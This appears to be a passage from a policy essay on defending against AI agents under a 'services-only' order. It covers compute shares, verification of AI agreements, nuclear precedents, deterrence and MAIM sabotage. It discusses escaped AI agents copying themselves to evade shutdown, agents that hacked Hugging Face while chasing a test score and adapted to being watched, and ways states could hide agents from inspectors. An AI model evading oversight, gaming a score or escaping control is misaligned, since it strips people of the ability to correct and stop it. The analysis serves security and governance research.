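| Everyone else against the United States, AI computing added since 2022 | 28% and 72% | 0.4 | 4% | 255 |

Discussions of a services-only order often treat the country with the most computing as one of its defenders. If the United States were the holdout, all other countries combined would have well under half as much AI computing as it has.

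A rogue actor has far less computing than the states in the table. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, which the industry uses as a unit. A gang with stolen cloud accounts could get one ten-thousandth of that, or about 1,700 chips. Each state in the table has more than a thousand times as much.

All of these shares are rough, and China's are the roughest. Federal Reserve staff (2026) describe their Chinese data as lower-bound estimates because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Pilz and colleagues found that China's share rose to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 before falling, but could not tell whether the rise was real or a result of thin data. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between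 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing would have been smuggled in. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, so the range leaves that total, and any defender's margin over China, uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

Forecasts also differ. Wu expects China to reach 30 percent of global computing by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes China will have about 15 percent of AI computing by 2031, up from about 11 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

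A country's share of AI computing also differs from what its government could put into security. Pilz and colleagues estimate that private owners held about 85 percent of AI supercomputer performance in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of that year. Those companies have customers to serve. The location of computers can also mislead, since a firm in one country can rent computers in another. Resources other than computing matter too. A war fought with drones would depend heavily on factories, and China is the world's largest manufacturer.

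### Great capability without a monopoly

Drexler distinguishes supercapabilities, which many systems might share, from superpowers, which at most one can have. This distinction is reassuring about a rogue actor, because if defenders have comparable abilities and ten thousand times the resources, it hardly matters how impressive the rogue's abilities are by present standards. Drexler also says the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system. Because research is spread over many groups, he finds it hard to imagine a plausible scenario with more AI capability inside one "box" than outside it.

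A holdout state doesn't need a superpower to break through the defense, though. The state with half the defender's resources doesn't have one by the definition Drexler takes from Bostrom, since its capabilities fall well short of the rest of civilization's combined. It still breaks through five times out of six in the worked example. Preventing a monopoly is close to sufficient against an escaped program, but it only rules out the worst case against a state.

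Drexler also compares one system with the world, whereas a government might command a whole national industry. If the holdout were the country with 72 percent of AI computing, it could control most of the world's capacity. He notes that applying AI to AI research could open a wide gap between the first and second contenders in a race, and that a strong lead in hacking or weapons technology could then be decisive. A leading state would be better placed to open such a gap than any rogue actor.

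### Far more defenses than weapons

Drexler thinks it is misleading to ask whether a technology favors attack or defense. In a note to his *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he objects that the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" assumes both sides deploy weapons and defenses on roughly the same scale. He expects AI to greatly expand the ability to design, build and deploy complex systems quickly, which would make it feasible for one side to deploy far more than the other. States could then build so many defensive systems that it would no longer matter if each one was a poor match for the weapon it was meant to stop.

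The missile model supports him on this point, even though it is the case where growth on both sides helps the attacker. Mediocre interceptors are good enough if there are ten for each missile. Ten missiles produce five strikes against ten interceptors but about 0.01 against 100, because each additional interceptor per missile halves the number that get through.

The difficulty is holding down the number of missiles, which Drexler would do by agreement. He wants rival states to deploy defenses together and verify what each has done, so that the defenses neutralize existing weapons and nobody can field new ones. Unlike spending, an agreement can give two rivals a large margin over each other at the same time, even if neither becomes richer or finds a better technology. Suppose two equal states have k = 0.1. If each spends half its budget on weapons and half on defense, each faces an attack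 as large as its defense, and each defense holds 9 percent of the time. If they agree to spend only a thousandth of their budgets on weapons and the rest on defense, each has a margin of 999, and both defenses hold 99 percent of the time.

If one of them withdraws and puts half its budget into weapons, the other still spends nearly everything on defense, but its margin drops from 999 to 2, and its defense holds 17 percent of the time. Against a smaller holdout, with a fifth of the defender's budget and half of that spent on weapons, the defender would have a margin of about ten and an even chance of holding.

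Drexler's proposal therefore needs the consent that a holdout has refused. The expanded capacity to build things would also help attackers, since factories that can make interceptors quickly can presumably make missiles too. Agreement among everyone else may even help the holdout, because if the others keep fewer weapons, it can spend less on protecting itself and more on attack.

Drexler proposes that states prepare plans for a later moment when the risks have become frightening enough that rivals want a way out. He doesn't ask them to change course now, and he thinks deployment might take years once that moment arrives, or in some scenarios months. The plan is reasonable for powers that reach that point together, but it gives little guidance to states that reach it while a rival has not.

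A state facing a rival that refuses limits can still fix the flaws in its own software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the rival's spending no longer matters once the defender has fixed every flaw. But a defender's safety from missiles depends on how many the other side builds. Against a holdout, a defense built on AI services is therefore most plausible for computer networks, provided that defenders such as hospitals fix their software, and least plausible for the weapons that great powers have relied on most.

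## Inspection and enforcement against a state that refuses

Two of the five conditions behind Drexler's plan require that defenders be permitted to inspect wherever they need to and to act on what they find. Extra resources can't replace either permission. A defender with ten thousand times a gang's computing power, for example, still needs someone with authority over the gang's machines to switch them off.

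To stop a dangerous agent, someone has to detect it, attribute it to whoever runs it, order them to stop it, and compel them if they refuse.

Suppose an escaped copy of the hospital's guard is running on rented servers in Ohio. The hosting company notices odd traffic, or a victim complains. The company traces the agent to a stolen account. Further attribution hardly matters, because nobody is defending the agent. The company can close the account under its terms of service. If it refused, police could get a warrant and seize the machines, and the company couldn't stop them. OpenAI didn't need the police to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents ran on its own computers.

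### The same chain against a great power

Detection is already harder, because a foreign government has no right to enter a rival's data centers. A treaty can grant that right, but only over states that join it, and usually only at the sites they have agreed to open. Otherwise outsiders depend on satellites, intercepted messages, spies and defectors, which can miss a great deal. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and Western governments learned how large the secret Soviet program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that such bans matter even when states violate them, partly because scientists could not admit to working on the weapons. A ban on AI agents might similarly slow a secret program. It would do less against a great power that openly rejected the ban and recruited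 for its program in public.

Attribution gets harder when the agent acts abroad. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but an attacker might be able to conceal a cyberattack or sabotage. An agent that breaks into a foreign network could belong to an army or a gang, or it could have escaped from a laboratory. A government that runs such an agent can claim that it escaped. OpenAI had full access to the logs and still took more than a week to recognize its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face, and foreign investigators would have only the victim's records.

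An order to a state has to come from a body with authority over it. The United Nations Security Council can issue orders that bind every member, but each of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can veto them. The Charter's rule that parties to a dispute abstain from voting doesn't apply to decisions on enforcement. A holdout with a permanent seat can therefore block any order against itself or an ally.

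Other states can still act without the Council by refusing to trade. Chips are the obvious target, because very few companies make the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Dutch firm makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. An embargo could badly hurt a holdout that imports its chips. It would slow China, which makes some of its own, and would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and own most of the computers. Even under a very painful embargo, a holdout may decide to accept the harm and keep refusing.

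Strictly speaking, compelling a state that refuses means war. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even a state with an enormous AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. He doubts that AI would make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker could never test the whole operation in advance and the defender could respond with decoys, randomized movements and other ways to deliver its weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) conclude that a preventive war against a peer would probably be extremely expensive for the United States even if it had a good chance of winning. Some strategists would instead threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects, but that threat is meant to deter the rival, so its success depends on what the rival fears.

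### An agent under a government's shelter

Suppose the escaped guard is running on servers in a country whose government ignores every request to shut it down. The government might have no capable police, might not believe the evidence, or might be pleased that the guard mostly attacks its rivals.

Detection and attribution work almost as well as they do at home, since the victims have their own logs and can usually trace the traffic to the servers. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. But the court has no police force to enforce this rule, and the local hosting company answers to the government that is ignoring the requests.

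Without that government's help, the defenders can still block traffic from the servers, fix the flaws the agent uses, freeze its money where it passes through their banks, and close any accounts it holds with companies in their own countries. They can also break into the servers. In July 2021 the ransomware gang REvil, which had members in Russia, attacked customers of the American software firm Kaseya. American agencies and foreign partners reportedly hacked the gang's servers that autumn and forced it offline. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested several members and said it had acted at the request of the United States. A month later Russia invaded Ukraine, and such cooperation largely ended.

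Hacking back may not work, because an agent that copies itself could move to other servers before the defenders disable the first ones. The host government may also treat the intrusion as an attack on its territory. Some governments, including that of the United States, claim a right to use force on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat there. Many other governments reject this doctrine, and nobody is likely to apply it to a nuclear power over a small number of servers.

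The sheltered agent has more time but still few resources, so the defenders' margin is as large as before. Even a tiny chance of success per attempt adds up over hundreds of attempts. Police would normally stop the agent long before then, but the government's protection lets it continue as long as it finds new targets and the government doesn't change its mind. The defenders may therefore have to keep holding it off without ever being able to remove it.

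### One model, two kinds of software

Verification matters most among states that have signed an agreement, because each may fear that another will secretly become a holdout. Inspectors for a services-only order could look for the buildings, electricity use and specialized chips that large-scale AI needs, but they would also have to find out what the chips were being used for.

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and so learn how close it is to weapons material. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI data center would find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computation. The hospital's flaw-finder and its autonomous guard could run the same model on the same chips and differ only in the surrounding software.

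Breakout, a quick move from permitted services to forbidden agents, is much harder to see than its nuclear counterpart. A country that breaks out with uranium has to run centrifuges for weeks or months, and inspectors on site would notice. A government might need only an afternoon of programming to turn its software services into an agent. An agent fit for war would take longer, because its developers would have to test it, connect it to weapons or intelligence systems, and probably train the model for long tasks. Some of this work could leave evidence, but firms that sell programming assistants also train their models on long tasks, so evidence of that training would look like ordinary business.

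Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and spread throughout the economy. They regard the popular proposal for an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the UN's nuclear inspection agency, as fundamentally flawed. States could accept nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power plant revealed little about their armed forces. Inspectors checking a general-purpose model would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which would expose the state's military plans and its companies' trade secrets.

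### What the verification proposals could check

Researchers have nonetheless proposed many ways to verify AI agreements. The broadest survey, the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the problem into checking that declared computing is used as its owner says and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Most proposals were designed for rules about training large models, so they fit a ban on agents imperfectly.

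| Method | Could it tell an agent from a service? | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and finding data centers | No | Low to moderate | Partly in use; weak for small or hidden sites |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | No | Low | New |
| Visits by inspectors | Only if they may read code and logs | High | Ready for basic visits |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Possibly, if they record the software that runs | Depends on what leaves the chip | Probably years away |
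| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Possibly, for network taps; unlikely for power meters | Depends on how the devices filter data | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, if someone who knows talks | Hard to limit | Ready, but reliability is unknown |
| Structured transparency | Possibly, if an automated inspector sees everything | Low in principle | A concept; parts of it are in use elsewhere |

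Koopmanschap and Barten think that because so few factories make advanced chips, a regime could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could halt production if tracking failed. Existing chips are harder to track. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. Finding the buildings that hold the chips is harder than finding their owners. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which is not meant to cover small ones, located only 15 percent of the chips.

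Satellites can pick out a data center of about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by its cooling equipment. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container and draws about 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. These estimates assume no concealment. If a state is hiding data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

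Counting chips could help limit how many agents a state could run, and so the damage from a breakout, even if it didn't find the agents themselves. But this works only if the limit also covers chips used for services, since the same chips run both. A services-only order that encouraged states to build vast numbers of services for their defense would also give each of them enough computing power to run a large force of agents.

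Some checks on location need little intrusion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers time how long a chip takes to answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. The paper rates this technique as novel and not invasive. It also describes physical inspection, an established but invasive method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise considers visits deployable now, though they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites an earlier assessment that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Inspectors can count machines by looking at them, but would have to read the software and logs to learn whether the machines run agents.

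Chips could report some information about their own workloads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveys mechanisms that include reliable measurements of a workload's size or operating hours. Neither measurement distinguishes an agent from a service, since a busy translation service also runs all day. Chips that log traces of the programs they execute would reveal much more. Baker and colleagues think such logs, or taps on the connections between chips, might let a verifier check even small uses of a powerful model, which their other methods would mostly miss. They also warn that a state could probably evade both until researchers solve several hard problems, such as how to trust a chip that a rival may have tampered with. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that chip mechanisms are possible in principle but may take several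 years to develop and deploy. It also describes a more ambitious design in which programmable devices would block forbidden workloads.

A device can block only what a rule defines, and nobody has a precise definition of an agent. If the rule limited every run to one hour, a state could let each run save notes for the next, and 24 permitted runs could pursue a goal continuously for a day. A rule against saved notes would also stop a hospital from giving its flaw-finder a list of the flaws it found last week. Drexler admits that there is no bright line between services and agents, so lawyers would argue over where the line falls, with each government defending its own systems.

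A large training run is fairly visible, and Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could confirm one by re-running samples of the declared work and comparing power use with the total the state reports. This can establish which model the state trained, but not how the state uses it later. Running an agent may also take so few chips that their power use falls within the meters' margin of error.

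People are still the most direct source of information about a state's intentions. A whistleblower can report that a cyber command has given its system a standing order, whatever the hardware looks like. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say that how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A small agent program needs few people. In the Soviet case, 17 years passed between the ban and Pasechnik's defection.

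### Structured transparency and its price

Drexler proposes controlling information more finely, so that a state can reveal one fact without revealing everything around it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) credits him with the name for this approach, structured transparency. In *Security without Dystopia* he describes mechanisms that designers could combine. A system can remove identifying details, accept only certain kinds of question, limit how many questions anyone may ask, delay answers until they have lost their military value, and require several parties to approve a sensitive search. AI programs could also examine raw records inside a sealed environment and report only evidence of a threat.

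Applied to agents, this could mean that two rivals jointly build an automated inspector and install it in each other's declared data centers. The inspector would read all the software and logs, including secret ones, and report only whether it found a system with an open-ended goal. This is the only proposal that would allow inspection of the relevant evidence without handing it to the rival. It would need a definition of an agent, complete records, and an inspector program that both sides trusted and neither had sabotaged. It would not cover undeclared data centers.

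Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust among the unsolved challenges, and the 2020 paper says that its methods are not complete solutions in themselves. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he adds that confidence in a verification system can grow from an imperfect base, which is plausible if the two sides have years to test it. His historical examples are encouraging. Washington and Moscow agreed to let surveillance aircraft fly over military facilities, admit inspectors to missile plants, and leave silos open to satellites. But these cases were easier because they concerned large objects that looked like weapons, whereas an inspector of AI would have to judge what a program is for.

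Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks monitoring may reveal more secrets as the technology improves. A monitor who learns how many chips are running, and when, can infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state could mobilize its computing for war. Better AI improves these inferences as well as the detection of cheating, and a rival can store data now and analyze it later with better systems. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticized work on new verification technology for concentrating almost entirely on its benefits for transparency. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, domestic opponents use the doubts to demand more access, and the demand increases the fear.

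Daley recalls the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. There were other disagreements, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that inspectors would have had to check. Daley sees both inspection numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. Negotiators of an agreement on AI agents would have to make the same judgment with much less to measure.

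Vaynman and Volpe propose changing the technology to make the evidence clearer. Leading states and companies could agree to run military AI on separate hardware or to mark it in ways that outsiders can check. Something somewhat similar happened with American and Soviet rockets. Long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground. Such markers would help states that want others to believe them, but a government hiding an agent would leave the marker off.

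Of these methods, only satellites and spying work without the other state's consent. Verification is meant to establish whether a state has kept its agents, and a great power that keeps them openly has already disclosed this. When a state blocks inspectors, the usual remedy is to presume that it is guilty, as Baker and colleagues mention in connection with nuclear treaties. The case then goes to whoever has the power to order and compel compliance. In the nuclear system, the IAEA refers such cases to the Security Council. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation out of their analysis. Daley insists on planning it in advance, including quick challenges and the loss of market access, because a regime that finds a forbidden model after its owner has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning".

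### North Korea and Iran

Two nuclear cases show what can happen after detection. In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to do without them. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples did not match North Korea's account of the plutonium it had made, and North Korea then refused further inspections. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon, but it expected the North to respond by going to war with South Korea, whose capital is within range of the North's artillery. The administration negotiated a freeze instead. The freeze collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a weapon. The Security Council imposed sanctions and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea carried out five more tests. In 2022 China and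 Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones.

Detection worked in this case, and for more than a decade the outside world had a fairly good idea of what was happening. But no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing the state to stop while that could still have prevented a weapon.

Iran came close to having a nuclear weapon but did not build one, and it denies that it ever wanted to. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days without an order from the Security Council. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then known to inspectors. In October 2026 IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his agency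 had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

The bombing also cut off the inspectors. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. By November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. They had also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA thinks would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. This is not evidence that Iran diverted any.

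Enforcement has since become harder. A new war began on February 28, 2026, with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear sites again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but none of the bombed sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions are met. He also suggested that the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Inspectors at a bombed site would learn this whatever the purpose of the request, so the trade-off between verification and spying can remain even after the disputed facilities are destroyed.

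Iran and North Korea differ most obviously in how much harm each could do in return. Iran fired missiles at Israel, but this did not stop the campaign, while North Korea could threaten a city of about ten million people with ordinary artillery even before it had a nuclear weapon. North Korea also borders China, which fought on its side in the 1950s and has a veto on the UN Security Council. Timing mattered too, because compulsion was most feasible before the first weapon existed. Two cases can't show how much each factor contributed, and willingness to attack also depends on who is in power. States that are able to compel others can also misjudge the threat, as the United States and its allies did in 2003 when they invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist.

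A middle power that built forbidden agents might therefore face what Iran faced. A great power would already have nuclear weapons, as North Korea does now, and in most cases a permanent seat on the Security Council before it built its first agent. Its opponents would have no period like the years when North Korea could still have been stopped.

Force would also achieve less against software, even where it was possible. Bombing a data center would hurt a middle power badly, because the chips may take years to replace. But a trained model fits on a few hard drives, and a government that expected an attack could store copies in several cities or in another country beforehand.

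## Deterring rogue agents and deterring nuclear powers

If nobody can safely force a nuclear power to give up its agents, other states can still try to discourage it from using them. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as when a hospital fixes its software and a gang of hackers moves on to an easier target. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in return, such as prison, sanctions or a counterattack. A nuclear power responds to threats of punishment but can make threats of its own, while an escaped agent may not respond to them at all.

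### When the threat of punishment is enough

A threat of punishment deters an attacker if the harm the attacker expects is greater than the gain:

chance of detection × chance of follow-through × harm > gain

Follow-through means the defender does what it threatened. Suppose a state is considering sending agents to steal designs from foreign companies, and it values the designs at 30 units. It believes the victims' governments have an 80 percent chance of tracing the theft and, if they do, a 50 percent chance of imposing sanctions that would do the state 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 units, so the theft isn't worth it.

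Now suppose the state has nuclear weapons and warns that it would treat the sanctions as an act of war. If the chance that the victims follow through falls to 10 percent, the expected harm is 8 and the threat fails. The victims could make the threat work again by raising that chance above 37.5 percent, or by keeping it at 10 percent and threatening more than 300 units of harm. But harsher punishment is also more frightening to carry out against a nuclear power, so a bigger threat may be less believable. How far the chance of follow-through falls depends on the punishment. Vladimir Putin compared Western sanctions to a declaration of war in March 2022, and the sanctions stayed in place, but NATO governments did not send troops to fight Russia in Ukraine.

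These numbers represent what the attacker believes, so a government that fully intends to punish will still fail to deter an attacker who thinks it is bluffing. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cares only about the average outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. Abecassis points out that states, like people, often avoid risks, so a threat could work even when the average outcome favors the attack. Abecassis adds that fear of falling behind could instead push leaders to take risks.

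Denial lowers the expected gain from theft, so good defenses can make a threat of punishment sufficient when it would fail by itself. If the state expects the theft to succeed only one time in five, its expected gain falls from 30 to 6, and even the weak threat worth 8 is enough to deter it, provided that the victims would also punish a failed attempt. Abecassis also notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation.

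### Threatening an escaped agent

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI system outside human control. Their paper comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They write that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI system is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can copy itself and obtain its own computing and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may have little effect on it. This is a prediction about how such a system would probably behave, since nobody has tried to deter one.

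Defenders have little to threaten a rogue agent with, even one described as self-preserving, because shutting down one copy out of a thousand does it almost no harm. The threat also has to be conditional. "Stop or we will shut you down" works only if the defenders would leave the agent running once it stopped, and no sensible defender would do that with an escaped agent. If the agent faces shutdown whatever it does, the threat only gives it a reason to hide.

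The agents that broke into Hugging Face adjusted to being watched, but they were pursuing a test score rather than trying to avoid punishment, so this is only weak evidence about deterrence. Defenders might instead offer an escaped agent something in return for giving itself up, but they would have trouble checking that no copies remained.

That leaves denial, which works against an agent whether or not it understands threats. Generous and colleagues recommend preparations that resemble parts of Drexler's plan. They want researchers to study rogue AI in realistic conditions on a machine with no outside connections, and governments to prepare response teams and resources in advance. They also want better secrecy, because developers currently train AI on the same methods that defenders use to detect malicious behavior.

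A gang that uses agents is easier to threaten, because its members can go to prison. The threat of punishment deters some criminals, though Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in Japan, which had the death penalty. A government friendly to the gang can make the threat almost ineffective. If the victims can identify the gang 80 percent of the time but then have only a 1 percent chance of reaching its members, a punishment that does 100 units of harm has an expected harm of 0.8 units.

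### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

To deter states, some strategists propose threatening their AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

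The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A state that had it alone might develop weapons no rival could resist, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. Rivals would have good reason to disable a project to build it before it got that far, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. Most of the debate is about the United States and China, with each government both making the threat and facing it.

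Sabotage would begin quietly and become more severe if the rival carried on. The steps run roughly as follows, with the knowledge that each would demand of the saboteur:

| Step | Example | What the saboteur has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing a laboratory's plans or a trained model | Which laboratories matter and who works there |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model during training | Which training run matters and how to reach it |
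| Overt cyberattack | Disabling the systems a data center depends on | Where the project runs and what flaws those systems have |
| Physical attack | Missiles against data centers or chip factories | Whether the target does anything more than serve consumers |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | How the rival would respond |

The gradual steps give the rival a chance to back down and let the saboteur see whether milder measures are enough. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The rivals would rely first on spying and later on agreed verification, and might eventually install joint off-switches.

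Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to keep their AI projects vulnerable. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could escape retaliation. Governments would not harden their AI projects against sabotage, and would build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians.

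States in a services-only order could not simply adopt MAIM. Its main red line, the activity that would trigger sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human help. Drexler's order would permit fully automated research if bounded services did it. An army could also run agents that attack foreign networks for years without ever using them to improve AI, which would break the services-only order without crossing MAIM's main red line.

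The plans also conflict because a services defense depends on fixing security flaws, while MAIM depends on each side's AI projects staying open to attack. A country could in principle protect its hospitals and leave its data centers exposed, but the two share a lot of software, and the companies that own the data centers have customers to protect.

### What rivals can see

A saboteur would need much more detailed information about a project than a satellite photograph can provide. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would focus too much on computing power, chips and data centers, when better algorithms, network designs and ways of using data can matter as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American policymakers and developers in January 2025 because it performed well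 with much less money and infrastructure than American developers used.

Misjudging a rival's progress could be dangerous in either direction. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to superintelligence and begin sabotage, when China is actually preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a powerful new design and respond too late. Each side would have reason to spread false information about its progress. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its work, so monitoring itself could raise tensions. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival reached it.

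Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that rivals who can't see each other's work may panic and attack early under any policy, and that MAIM would at least give them reasons to open their projects to inspection.

The reply is fair about the race, but it doesn't explain how the inspections would begin. Abecassis calls the reasoning circular, because a government can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections only if it can already tell when the rival has crossed a line. The government could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but he considers that unprecedented.

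When a holdout keeps its agents openly, its opponents do not have to discover that the agents exist, but they would still need to know where the agents run and which ones matter. If they mistakenly struck a data center that serves hospitals, they would lose support and the agents would keep running.

### Delay or defeat

Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. Abecassis notes that developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never stopped them. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. Games also reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them.

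A rival could also make its projects harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) mention underground data centers, training spread over many sites, and work that moves elsewhere after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) add that a large project could use its own AI systems to find and fix security flaws until even a well-funded government had trouble getting in. They also expect better algorithms and chips to eventually reduce the need for large data centers, so they think deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

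Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's projects are very exposed. Leading developers need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival that tried to close all these gaps would fall behind its competitors while doing so.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a government loses its AI program whether it obeys the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well defy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection, may choose less risky methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to talk.

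This reply helps more with a government that is still deciding how to build its next model than with one that already has agents. Sabotage can usefully delay a rival that is about to pull far ahead. The delay matters less once a holdout has trained its model and stored copies, because running agents takes much less computing than training a leading model. A saboteur could still limit how many agents run at once by disabling their data centers, but would have to keep doing so for as long as the holdout kept rebuilding.

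### Where the red lines would be

AI improves in small steps, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a government takes many small steps, none serious enough to justify an attack. Research could be automated this way, with AI taking over a little more of the work each year. A rival that waits for full automation has little time to respond. Abecassis thinks the last stage could plausibly go too quickly for a rival to notice and act, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish, so any estimate of the warning time is a guess.

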